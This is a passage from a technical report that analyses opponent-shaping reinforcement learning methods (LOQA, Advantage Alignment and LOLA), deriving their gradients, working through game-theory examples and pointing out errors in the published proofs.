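where $A^2_k$ is the opponent's advantage at step $k$. Each of the agent's moves now carries a single number, which measures how much better or worse the opponent did at that step than it could have expected. On small random problems with five states and four actions, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the estimator is unbiased and has low variance when the critic is perfect. With an imperfect critic it trades some of the noise for bias.

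Loaded DiCE also has a discount, $\lambda$, that gives less weight to moves from the distant past. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, $\lambda$ affects only second and higher derivatives, so it should make no difference to LOQA. The pseudocode in the LOQA paper applies $\lambda$ differently, and it multiplies by the agent's advantages when it should use the opponent's. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper alone would do better to start from the original loaded DiCE than from this pseudocode.

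Aghajohari and colleagues used loaded DiCE in the Coin Game. For the prisoner's dilemma they used a simpler method, making only two rewards differentiable at each step. This is enough to learn tit-for-tat, in which the agent responds one round later.

Neither option removes the noise in $\hat Q^2$. A random player's discounted return over 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma has a standard deviation of about 4, while its two Q-values differ by only 1. The published algorithm compares one such return with the critic's estimate of the average return for the other action. If the opponent cooperates early in the game, the modelled probability of that cooperation is 95% when the return that follows is one standard deviation above average, and under 1% when it is one standard deviation below. Large batches average out much of this noise, but some bias remains because the softmax of a noisy value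 does not, on average, equal the softmax of the true value.

### Why only the taken action has a gradient

In an exact version of LOQA, every Q-value in the softmax would depend on the agent's parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derive the gradient for that case:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\sum_b\hat\pi^2(b\mid s_t)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\big[Q^2(s_t,b_t)-Q^2(s_t,b)\big].$$

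The agent makes an opponent's action more likely by raising that action's value relative to the average over all actions. But a recorded game contains the consequences of only one action per step, so the values of the other actions have to come from the critic, a network with its own parameters, $\phi^2$. The critic's output depends indirectly on the agent's policy, because the critic learned from games against that agent. But its formula doesn't contain the agent's parameters, $\theta^1$, so the software can't differentiate through this dependence. LOQA therefore treats the values of the untaken actions as constants.

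This shortcut changes the gradient. With $x$ for the estimated return and $S$ for the sum over the untaken actions, as before,

$$\log\hat\pi^2=x-\log(e^x+S),\qquad \frac{d\log\hat\pi^2}{dx}=1-\frac{e^x}{e^x+S}=1-\hat\pi^2,$$

and by the chain rule

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)=\big(1-\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat Q^2(s_t,b_t).$$

The factor in front shrinks the shaping term as the modelled probability of the taken action rises. The term keeps half its strength at a probability of 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9.

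The table shows how much the shortcut matters for the two random players. It gives the average update per round to the agent's two probabilities, computed with exact Q-values.

| | Change in $p$ (after cooperation) | Change in $q$ (after defection) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| LOQA's shaping term | +0.70 | −0.26 |
| Sum of the two | +0.20 | −0.76 |
| Shaping term with both Q-values differentiated | +0.96 | −0.96 |

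With LOQA's shaping term, $p$ rises and $q$ falls, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat from a start where naive learners move towards constant defection. The shortcut keeps the signs right but weakens the shaping term and biases it towards unconditional cooperation. Raising $p$ and $q$ by the same amount makes the agent cooperate more whatever the opponent does, which gives the opponent no extra reason to cooperate, so the $p$ and $q$ components of the exact shaping term sum to zero. In LOQA's version they sum to +0.44, though here the ordinary gradient more than cancels this bias.

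The result also depends on the size of the payoffs. Halving every payoff doesn't change the strategic situation, but it moves the softmax closer to uniform and weakens the shaping term relative to the ordinary gradient. The total change in $p$ then falls from +0.20 to −0.10, and the agent stops learning to reward cooperation. LOLA's results depended similarly on its assumed step size $\eta$. Duque and colleagues later multiplied the Q-values by an adjustable factor $\beta$, which acts as a temperature.

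### Opponents that hardly ever vary

Suppose the opponent cooperates 99% of the time and the softmax of its Q-values gives cooperation the same probability. When the opponent cooperates, the shaping term has only 1% of its full strength. When it defects, the term has 99%, but this happens in only one round in a hundred. The agent therefore learns almost nothing more about rewarding cooperation, and it learns about punishing defection from very few rounds.

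Aghajohari and colleagues saw something like this in the prisoner's dilemma. After a while the games consisted almost entirely of mutual cooperation, and the agents became less likely to retaliate. They don't attribute the weaker retaliation to the damping factor, and the lack of defections could explain it without any damping. They trained with an exploration rate of 0.2, which normally means that a fifth of moves are random. This presumably helps by keeping some defections in the data.

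The damping depends on the modelled probability, which can be far from the opponent's actual behaviour. In the earlier example, the opponent cooperates 99% of the time although it would gain 1 point by defecting. LOLA's look-ahead predicted that this opponent would keep cooperating. LOQA's softmax depends only on the Q-values, so it gives a 27% probability of cooperation, which is a much better prediction of the opponent's future behaviour.

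However, much of that benefit is lost in the update. The LOQA paper's derivation assumes games in which the opponent follows the modelled policy $\hat\pi^2$, but the code uses games against the real opponent. In those games the opponent nearly always cooperates and the agent's critic predicts this, so the agent's advantage is close to zero when the opponent cooperates. In this example, the shaping term averages about a twentieth of what it would be if the modelled opponent had played the games. LOQA can therefore detect that its policy has become exploitable but still be slow to correct it. More varied opponents would help, and training against past versions of the agent provides some.

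### Continuous actions

The Coin Game has four moves, so the sum in the softmax has four terms. In a negotiation where a player can propose any amount between 0 and 5, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proposals. Duque and colleagues derive the gradient for this case:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^2(b\mid s)=\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,b)-\int\pi^2(b'\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,b')\,db'.$$

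They call the integral intractable and conclude that LOQA is hard to scale to continuous actions. One could approximate the softmax's denominator by using the critic to estimate the values of a large sample of proposals. The integral in the gradient is a bigger problem, because it requires knowing how the agent's policy affects the opponent's return from every proposal the opponent might have made, and the games only contain the proposals it did make.

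Differentiating only the Q-value of the taken action, as LOQA does, would remove the integral. A single proposal among infinitely many has zero probability, so the damping factor becomes 1 and only $\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s,b)$ remains. Duque and colleagues make this simplification for all games, even those with a few discrete moves, which reduces the shaping term to a product of the two players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the resulting algorithm as suitable for continuous actions and more than two agents.

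## How does Advantage Alignment turn shaping into a product of advantages?

Advantage Alignment trains an agent with an ordinary policy gradient and changes one number in it. At every step, a modified advantage takes the place of the agent's own advantage:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t .$$

Here $A^1_t$ is short for $A^1(s_t,a_t,b_t)$, the agent's advantage at step $t$, and $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage at the same step. The product on the right is the shaping term. Its bracket sums the agent's advantages so far, with recent steps counting more, to measure how well the game has gone for the agent. $A^2_t$ measures how well the current step goes for the opponent, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the shaping term.

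The term raises the probability of moves that help the opponent if the game has gone well for the agent, and of moves that hurt the opponent if the game has gone badly. Duque and colleagues derive this rule from the same softmax that LOQA uses, but it needs neither DiCE nor a softmax of noisy returns.

### The derivation

Duque and colleagues assume that every player learns to maximise its own return, and that the opponent picks action $b$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(\beta Q^2(s,b)\big)$. Because the opponent keeps learning, its behaviour will change whenever its Q-values do, and the softmax determines by how much.

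The starting point is LOQA's shaping term. With $k$ for the step at which the opponent acts, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\gamma^kA^1_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

**Drop the normalising sum.** The logarithm of the softmax has two parts:

$$\log\hat\pi^2(b_k\mid s_k)=\beta Q^2(s_k,b_k)-\log\sum_{b'}\exp\big(\beta Q^2(s_k,b')\big).$$

Duque and colleagues keep only $\beta Q^2(s_k,b_k)$. Their main text presents this as an approximation, but on average it costs nothing if the advantages are exact. The sum runs over all of the opponent's actions, so its gradient depends on the state and not on what anyone did there. The agent's advantage averages zero in every state, by definition, and zero times a fixed gradient is zero. (If the critic is wrong, the advantages may not average zero, and then the omission does matter.)

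Leaving out the whole sum also removes LOQA's damping factor and its bias towards unconditional cooperation.

**Expand the Q-value by one step.** The value of the opponent's action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q^2(s_k,b_k)=\mathbb{E}\big[r^2_k+\gamma V^2(s_{k+1})\mid s_k,b_k\big].$$

Duque and colleagues differentiate only $V^2(s_{k+1})$. This isn't quite right, because the agent's policy in state $s_k$ also affects the opponent's current reward and which state comes next. For two random players in the prisoner's dilemma, the missing part averages out, because the agent's cooperation is worth 2 to the opponent whatever the opponent does. In a game where players gain by matching each other's moves, it generally wouldn't average out.

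**Apply the policy gradient theorem.** This is the result behind the REINFORCE estimator. Here it gives the effect of the agent's later moves on the opponent's value, so the opponent's advantages appear where the agent's own usually stand:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^2(s_{k+1})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t>k}\gamma^{t-k-1}A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

**Reorder the sums.** Putting the pieces together gives a double sum over pairs of steps, an earlier step $k$ and a later step $t$. One can group the pairs by the later step instead of the earlier one:

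$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\gamma^kA^1_k\sum_{t>k}\gamma^{t-k}A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The only gradient left is that of the agent's own log-probability. Every other term is a number that ordinary training already computes.

The two random players from the LOQA discussion provide a check. The agent's advantage in a round averages +1 when the opponent cooperates and −1 when it defects. In the next round, the agent gives the opponent 2 more points by cooperating than by defecting. Each of the opponent's moves has a probability of one half, so with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.96$ each round contributes +0.96 to $p$, the probability of cooperating after a cooperation, and −0.96 to $q$, the probability of cooperating after a defection. Both values match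 the exact shaping term.

The agreement is less complete when the policy also depends on the agent's own last move. The opponent's Q-value is an average over the moves the agent might have made in round $k$, but a recorded game contains only one such move, which affects both $A^1_k$ and the next state. Between random players, $A^1_k$ is +0.5 after mutual cooperation and +1.5 when the agent defects against a cooperator. The formula's push toward generosity is therefore three times as strong after the agent has exploited the opponent as after both have cooperated, whereas the exact shaping term would be equally strong in both cases. The signs are still right, and so is the average over the agent's own moves. LOQA has the same problem because it also uses a single recorded game.

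### The powers of gamma

The derivation above ends with a different power of $\gamma$ from the published formula. The comparison below is a check original to this report.

A direct calculation gives each product $A^1_kA^2_t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, which is $\gamma^k$ for the earlier step times $\gamma^{t-k}$ for the time between the two. In the same notation, the last line of Duque and colleagues' derivation has $\gamma^{t+k+1}$. The final formula has $\gamma^{2t-k+1}$, although it is supposed to be only a rearrangement of that line. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weights at step 10 are as follows.

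| | Weight | Earlier step $k=9$ | Earlier step $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | $\gamma^t$ | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Last line of the published derivation | $\gamma^{t+k+1}$ | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Published final formula | $\gamma^{2t-k+1}$ | 0.28 | 0.11 |

There seem to be two slips with the exponent. In the policy gradient theorem, steps count from $s_{k+1}$, but Duque and colleagues switch to counting from the start of the game and leave the exponent unchanged. The exponent then changes when they regroup the sums, although regrouping can't change an exponent.

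In the version that Duque and colleagues submitted for review, one line of the appendix nearly matches the direct calculation. That line leaves the past advantages undiscounted and has one extra factor of $\gamma$ in front, although the line above it discounts them. The later version discounts them in both lines.

So the discount on past advantages doesn't follow from the two assumptions, but it may still be a sensible choice. An undiscounted sum of noisy advantages tends to grow as the game gets longer, while the discounted sum stays bounded. Discounting also gives recent rounds more weight. Suppose an agent has an advantage of +0.5 in each of ten rounds, then −1.5 in each of the next two. The undiscounted sum is +2.0, so the agent goes on rewarding the opponent. With $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted sum is about −0.2, and the agent has begun to retaliate.

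There is also a third weighting. In their appendix, Duque and colleagues replace the powers of $\gamma$ with $1/(1+t)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\frac{1}{1+t}\Big(\sum_{k<t}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Weighting by $1/(1+t)$ makes the sum close to a plain average of the past advantages. Duque and colleagues write that their implementation uses this version because it includes more terms and works better in practice. But the description they published with their code gives the discounted formula. Their settings for the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game also list a separate discount factor of 0.9 for Advantage Alignment, which the $1/(1+t)$ version does not use. It is therefore hard to tell which weighting produced which result.

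The discounted formula appears in two later papers, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). The second fine-tunes language models with Advantage Alignment.

### Four sign cases

The sign of the product determines whether the shaping term makes a move more or less likely. The names in the table come from a Coin Game experiment in which Duque and colleagues switch off one case at a time.

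| Agent's past advantages | Opponent's advantage from the current step | Effect on the agent's move | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Cooperative |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Spiteful |

Piche and colleagues explain the term by splitting it differently. The vector $A^2_t\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)$ is roughly the direction in which the agent would change its policy to benefit the opponent. The sum of past advantages determines whether the agent moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

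This produces reciprocity only if the sign of the agent's past advantages reflects what the opponent did. In the prisoner's dilemma between random players, the agent's advantage is +0.5 or +1.5 if the opponent cooperates and −0.5 or −1.5 if it defects, whatever the agent played. In other games, the sign reflects the opponent's actions less reliably. In the Coin Game, for example, an agent may do well for a while because coins happened to appear next to it, and the formula would attribute that luck to the opponent. Such errors should mostly cancel over many games, but they add noise.

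The policy must also depend on whether the past was good or bad. If the agent saw only the current round, the updates towards helping and hurting the opponent would change the same action probabilities and largely cancel. In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues therefore use a recurrent network that takes the whole history as input. In their negotiation game, the agent sees the previous round's proposals so that it can check whether the opponent made a greedy one.

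As with LOQA, the agent learns little about reciprocity from an opponent whose behavior hardly ever varies. The shaping term is also zero in the first round, because there are no earlier rounds to sum over, so it doesn't directly affect the agent's opening move.

### A worked example

Suppose $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and the agent has just made a move that slightly hurts its own return (advantage −0.2) and greatly helps the opponent's (advantage +1.5). An ordinary policy gradient would make this move less likely.

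If the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages is +0.8, the modified advantage is

$$A^*_t=-0.2+0.3\times0.9\times0.8\times1.5=+0.124,$$

and the agent becomes more likely to make the move again in that situation. If the sum is −0.8, the modified advantage is

$$A^*_t=-0.2-0.3\times0.9\times0.8\times1.5=-0.524,$$

and the agent turns against the move more than twice as strongly as self-interest alone would make it. The sign flips when the past advantages add up to about +0.49, so a mildly positive history isn't enough to make this favour worthwhile.

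The reverse holds for a selfish move whose advantage is +0.2 for the agent and −1.5 for the opponent. Its modified advantage is −0.124 after the good history and +0.524 after the bad one.

These numbers are used only in training. The finished agent doesn't compute advantages while it plays, and any reciprocity it shows comes from many such updates to its policy.

### The plain form and the PPO form

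One round of training is short. The players play a batch of games, two critics learn from each player's rewards, and the software computes both players' advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which blends the critic's predictions with the rewards that actually followed. It can keep the sum of past advantages as a running total $C_t$, starting from $C_0=0$:

$$C_{t+1}=\gamma\,(C_t+A^1_t).$$

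In the plain form, Duque and colleagues add the shaping term to the ordinary policy gradient. They also define a second form, Proximal Advantage Alignment, which puts $A^*_t$ into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO compares the probability of each recorded action under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that played the games. Once this ratio has moved more than a small margin $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, clipping removes any further gain from moving it. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio, the objective is

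$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big\{\rho_tA^*_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^*_t\big\}\Big].$$

PPO needs no changes, because Advantage Alignment's shaping term contains only the agent's own action probabilities. LOQA's shaping term contains the log-probability of a modelled opponent's action, which PPO's ratio doesn't include.

Duque and colleagues tried both forms in three games. The plain form did better in the Coin Game and in negotiation. The PPO form did better in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. They don't report the size of the differences or explain them. PPO may have helped in Commons Harvest because the agents learn from images and only six copies of the game run at once, compared with batches of 16,384 in the negotiation experiments. Each update therefore uses few games, which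 makes PPO's limit on policy changes more important.

The advantages can also be estimated in different ways. Piche and colleagues found critics unpromising for language models, where earlier work had reported unstable training. They instead play several games from the same random seed and subtract the average return of the other games from each game's return. However the advantages are estimated, training requires the opponent's advantages and therefore its rewards, as in LOQA.

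### More than two players

With $n$ players, the opponent's advantage becomes a sum over all the others:

$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t .$$

The derivation is the same with more than two players. Each co-player has its own modelled policy, which leads to its own product of advantages. This adds little computation, since the software needs one more set of advantages per extra player and sums them.

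However, the formula uses a single record of the past for all co-players. If one of six co-players harms the agent, the bracket turns negative and the term favours moves that lower the total advantage of all six, including the five who did nothing. The formula favours retaliation against an individual, such as zapping the one agent who raided a bush, only insofar as it lowers that total.

The $n$-player form also makes it easy to compare Advantage Alignment with training on shared rewards. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* points out that if the factor in front of the other players' advantages always equalled 1, the agent would be maximising everyone's summed rewards. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the factor equals 1 when the past sum is about +3.7. Advantage Alignment thus resembles shared-reward training, except that the weight on other players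 rises and falls with the agent's own past advantages, and can drop below zero, instead of staying fixed at 1.

### Continuous actions

Advantage Alignment has no normalising sum, so it avoids the integral that made LOQA hard to scale to continuous actions. It needs $A^2_t$ only for the actions the players took, and the agent's own log-probability becomes a log-density, which has a simple formula.

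In the negotiation game, the agent's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The agent draws a sample and squashes it into the range from 0 to 5 to get its proposal. Duque and colleagues saw training become unstable when proposals clustered near the maximum of 5, where the squashing makes the log-density hard to compute accurately, though they aren't certain of the cause. They kept the best checkpoint from each run rather than the last.

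### What beta does

In the derivation, $\beta$ is the inverse of the softmax temperature. A high value means the opponent nearly always takes its best action. At zero, the opponent ignores its Q-values, which would make shaping pointless. In the experiments, Duque and colleagues treated $\beta$ as a weight to tune, using 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3.0 in negotiation.

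These values aren't comparable across games, because doubling every payoff doubles the agent's own advantage but quadruples the product of two advantages. Anyone applying the method to a new game has to search for a suitable value.

In the example of the two random players, the ordinary gradient changes $p$ by −0.50 per round and the shaping term changes it by $+0.96\beta$, so the agent starts to reward cooperation only if $\beta$ exceeds about 0.52. Yet Duque and colleagues trained agents resembling tit-for-tat with $\beta = 0.3$. A smaller $\beta$ can work because the ordinary gradient lowers $p$ and $q$ by the same amount, while the shaping term widens the gap between them. If the gap gets wide enough before $p$ reaches zero, cooperating increases even a naive learner's return. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* argues that the critic's errors may also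 help early in training.

Piche and colleagues set $\beta=0$ in a text version of the prisoner's dilemma and two negotiation games, leaving the rest of the training unchanged, including the buffer of past agents. All three runs in each game ended in greedy play, so the buffer alone doesn't produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average reward fell from 2.96 to 1.0.

A larger $\beta$ can make agents easier to exploit, as Duque and colleagues found in Commons Harvest, where they took the best of ten runs for each value. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, the agents guarded their own bushes, zapped intruders and ate with moderate restraint. At 2, most runs produced agents that followed fixed paths and left part of every bush untouched. These agents earned the most as a group, but greedy newcomers could exploit them. The agents trained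 at 1 did best in the final evaluation, which included such newcomers.

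## Do the proofs about LOLA, LOQA and Nash equilibria hold?

In their abstract, Duque and colleagues claim to prove that existing opponent-shaping methods "implicitly perform Advantage Alignment". Two of their theorems support this claim, and a third concerns Nash equilibria. In plain words:

- LOQA's shaping term is the same as Advantage Alignment's, except that each of the agent's past advantages carries an extra factor.
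- LOLA's update is an ordinary policy gradient with products of the two players' advantages added to the agent's advantage, provided that the gradients of the opponent's policy have a certain geometry.
- If both players already play a Nash equilibrium, Advantage Alignment leaves their policies unchanged.

The LOQA theorem holds for an idealised version of LOQA. The LOLA proof fails, although a similar result is true in a simple case. The Nash theorem is true for deterministic equilibria but false for some equilibria in which players randomise. The checks and worked examples are original to this report. The proofs are essentially the same in the version submitted to ICLR 2025 and the later version that names the authors.

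### LOQA as Advantage Alignment

The two methods start from the same gradient, except that LOQA's contains the damping factor $1-\hat\pi^2$. One can therefore repeat the Advantage Alignment derivation and carry the factor along:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}\big(1-\hat\pi^2(b_k\mid s_k)\big)A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The proof is little more than this substitution. It is sound, but it has the same gaps as the original derivation, including the doubtful powers of $\gamma$.

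Duque and colleagues write that the shaping terms in LOQA and Advantage Alignment differ "only by a scalar". However, that scalar varies between past steps and is inside the sum, so it can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the agent's advantage was +1.0 at a step where the opponent's move had a modelled probability of 0.9, and −0.6 at a step where the probability was 0.2. Without discounting, the plain sum is +0.4, so Advantage Alignment favours moves that help the opponent. LOQA weights each advantage by one minus the probability, which gives $0.1\times1.0-0.8\times0.6=-0.38$, so it favours moves that hurt the opponent.

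The proof also treats $\hat\pi^2$ as fixed once the state and the opponent's action are known. But Aghajohari and colleagues' algorithm computes $\hat\pi^2$ from the rewards in the same recorded game that supplies the gradient, so it varies with those rewards too. In the earlier example of a random player's noisy returns, the factor is about 0.05 after a high return and 0.99 after a low one for the same move. LOQA therefore learns about twenty times as strongly from games that went badly for the opponent, and the theorem's formula omits this effect.

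*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* says Duque and colleagues proved that controlling other players through their Q-values is "equivalent" to a policy gradient with the modified advantage. "Equivalent" seems too strong. The two are closely related, and they would match on average if the values were exact, the discounting were corrected and the agent's effect on the opponent's immediate reward could be ignored.

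### LOLA as Advantage Alignment

The first-order expansion of LOLA's objective has the full gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1 .$$

The term with the second derivative of $V^1$ prepares the agent for the step the opponent is about to take. The shaping term, which has the second derivative of $V^2$, changes that step. Foerster and colleagues drop the first term, but Duque and colleagues drop the shaping term instead in their proof. They also attribute to Foerster and colleagues an estimator that uses the agent's rewards, whereas the original uses the opponent's.

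Omitting the shaping term is a substantive error because it turns LOLA into a different method, LookAhead. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* reports that LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the proof had no other errors, the theorem would therefore describe LookAhead instead of LOLA.

**The reordered sum.** The estimator of the second derivative multiplies two sums of log-probability gradients, one for each player. For a reward at step $t$, every move the agent has made so far pairs with every move the opponent has made so far. Duque and colleagues regroup these pairs by the total of their step numbers, $S$:

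$$\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t}a_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{t}b_l\Big)=\sum_{S=0}^{t}\sum_{k=0}^{S}a_k\,b_{S-k}.$$

At $t=1$ the left side is $a_0b_0+a_0b_1+a_1b_0+a_1b_1$. The right side is $a_0b_0+a_0b_1+a_1b_0$, so the product $a_1b_1$ is missing. The rule is standard for multiplying infinite series, but these sums stop at $t$. For the last reward in a game of 16 steps, the right side contains only 136 of the 256 products.

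As a result, the proof credits moves with the wrong rewards. If the agent moves at step 5 and the opponent at step 6, the two moves can jointly affect every reward from step 6 onwards, but the proof credits them only with rewards from step 11 onwards. A later line replaces Q-values with advantages, which is valid only if at least one of the two moves happens at the step in question. After the faulty regrouping, both moves come before that step for most pairs in a long game.

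**The orthonormal basis.** The theorem also assumes that the gradients $\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(b\mid s)$, one for each action in each state, form an orthonormal basis. This means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. No policy can satisfy this condition, because the probabilities in a state always sum to 1:

$$\sum_b\pi^2(b\mid s)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(b\mid s)=\nabla_{\theta^2}\sum_b\pi^2(b\mid s)=\nabla_{\theta^2}1=0 .$$

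Perpendicular vectors can't cancel out like this, but with two actions the gradients point in opposite directions. For example, if a single sigmoid parameter sets the probability $p$ of cooperating, the gradients are $1-p$ for cooperation and $-p$ for defection.

The contradiction can be seen in a lemma that Duque and colleagues derive from the same assumption. According to the lemma, a gradient step changes the probability of each action in proportion to $\pi(a\mid s)^2A(a\mid s)$. If a player cooperates 80% of the time and earns 1 point more by cooperating than by defecting, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The probability of cooperating would then rise by 0.128 units and the probability of defecting would fall by only 0.032, so the two would add up to more than 1.

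**What survives.** A correct version exists for an opponent with two actions and one sigmoid parameter per state, such as a player in the prisoner's dilemma who remembers one round. One has to start from LOLA's real shaping term and group each pair of moves by the later of the two. Part of the shaping term is then

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\sum_{k<t}w_k\,\bar A^1_k\Big)A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad w_k=d(s_k)\,p_k(1-p_k).$$

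Here $\bar A^1_k$ is the agent's advantage from the opponent's move at step $k$, averaged over the moves the agent might have made. The weight $w_k$ combines $p_k$, the opponent's probability of cooperating in state $s_k$, with $d(s_k)$, the discounted number of visits to that state.

Like Advantage Alignment, this expression multiplies the agent's past advantages by the opponent's current one. The formula in the published theorem is less similar, because it pairs each of the agent's present and later advantages with the opponent's advantage $t$ steps earlier.

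LOLA and Advantage Alignment still differ in two ways. First, LOLA's shaping term has another part, which Advantage Alignment lacks, from pairs in which the opponent moves at the same time as the agent or later. Among other things, this part rewards the agent for leading the game into states where the opponent's profitable moves also benefit the agent. Second, LOLA weights its shaping by $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is only 0.0099 if the opponent cooperates 99% of the time, so its shaping is then weak. Advantage Alignment has no such weight because it assumes that the opponent's behaviour will follow its Q-values, however small the opponent's next gradient step is.

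So both methods multiply advantages, but for large networks this is an analogy and not a theorem. The submitted paper lists a proof for LOLA "and its variations" as a contribution, yet Duque and colleagues give no separate argument for POLA or any other variant. They also prove nothing about M-FOS or Best Response Shaping, which the abstract's phrase "existing opponent shaping methods" seems to include.

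### Preservation of Nash equilibria

The argument for the Nash theorem is that, in equilibrium, all the actions a player takes with positive probability must have the same Q-value, since otherwise the player would gain by choosing the best one more often. Each of these actions therefore has zero advantage. This makes the ordinary policy gradient zero, and also the shaping term, which contains the opponent's advantage as a factor.

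The conclusion is right for deterministic equilibria. If neither player randomises, only one pair of actions occurs in each state, and the state's value is the Q-value of that pair. Both players' advantages are therefore zero in every recorded game.

However, this reasoning doesn't need an equilibrium, so in the deterministic case the theorem's result isn't specific to Nash equilibria. Two players who cooperate unconditionally are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting, but their recorded advantages are also zero. Their policies stay the same because the games contain no variation to learn from.

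Equilibria with randomisation are a better test. Chicken, one of the games that Lee and colleagues use, has two players who drive towards each other and either swerve or go straight:

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player swerves half the time, whatever happened before. Swerving and going straight then both earn 2 on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game as well as of a single round. A player's actions don't affect later rounds, so its advantage in a round is its payoff minus 2.

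The agent gets 3 or 1 by swerving and 4 or 0 by going straight, so each action has an average advantage of zero, as the proof requires. But Advantage Alignment uses the advantage of a pair of actions, $A(s,a,b)$, which is ±1 when the agent swerves and ±2 when it goes straight. The agent's action also affects the opponent's average advantage, which is +1.5 if the agent swerves (the opponent gets 3 or 4) and −1.5 if the agent goes straight (the opponent gets 1 or 0).

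Now suppose both players remember the last round, and both swerved in it. The agent's advantage from that round is +1, and the advantages from earlier rounds average to zero. The shaping term multiplies this +1 by +1.5 for swerving and by −1.5 for going straight, so it makes swerving more likely. The ordinary policy gradient is zero on average, so it doesn't cancel this change.

I assume one sigmoid parameter for each of the four possible memories. The next table gives the average push on each parameter towards swerving, as a multiple of $\beta\gamma^2$.

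| Last round | Agent's advantage in it | Push towards swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerved | +1 | +0.75 |
| Only the agent swerved | −1 | −0.75 |
| Only the opponent swerved | +2 | +1.50 |
| Both went straight | −2 | −1.50 |

The agent learns to swerve more often after the opponent has swerved and less often after the opponent has gone straight, so it moves away from the equilibrium and towards reciprocity. The signs of these changes don't depend on how one discounts past advantages, so correcting the powers of $\gamma$ wouldn't make the theorem hold.

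Using the proof's averaged advantage in the algorithm wouldn't help either. The players move simultaneously, so an advantage that depends only on the opponent's move carries no information about the agent's current move. The shaping term would then average to zero in every situation, in or out of equilibrium, and the method would no longer shape the opponent.

The theorem does hold on average for two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, the agent's advantage averages zero for each move it makes, and the opponent's advantage is always the negative of the agent's, so it averages zero too. The theorem fails in Chicken because swerving doesn't change the agent's average payoff but is worth 3 points to the opponent.

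Leaving the equilibrium in Chicken could well be an improvement, since mutual swerving would give each player 3 instead of 2. But Duque and colleagues present the theorem as assurance that their updates won't move agents away from equilibrium strategies, and LOLA offers no such assurance. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* illustrates LOLA's problem with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. Each has a small incentive to pedal forwards, but both lose if their efforts don't balance. LOLA agents push harder because each expects the other to give way, and both end up worse off than in equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, two identical riders each go from a loss of 0 to 0.44. In Chicken the push is towards reciprocity, so there is less reason to expect such harm.

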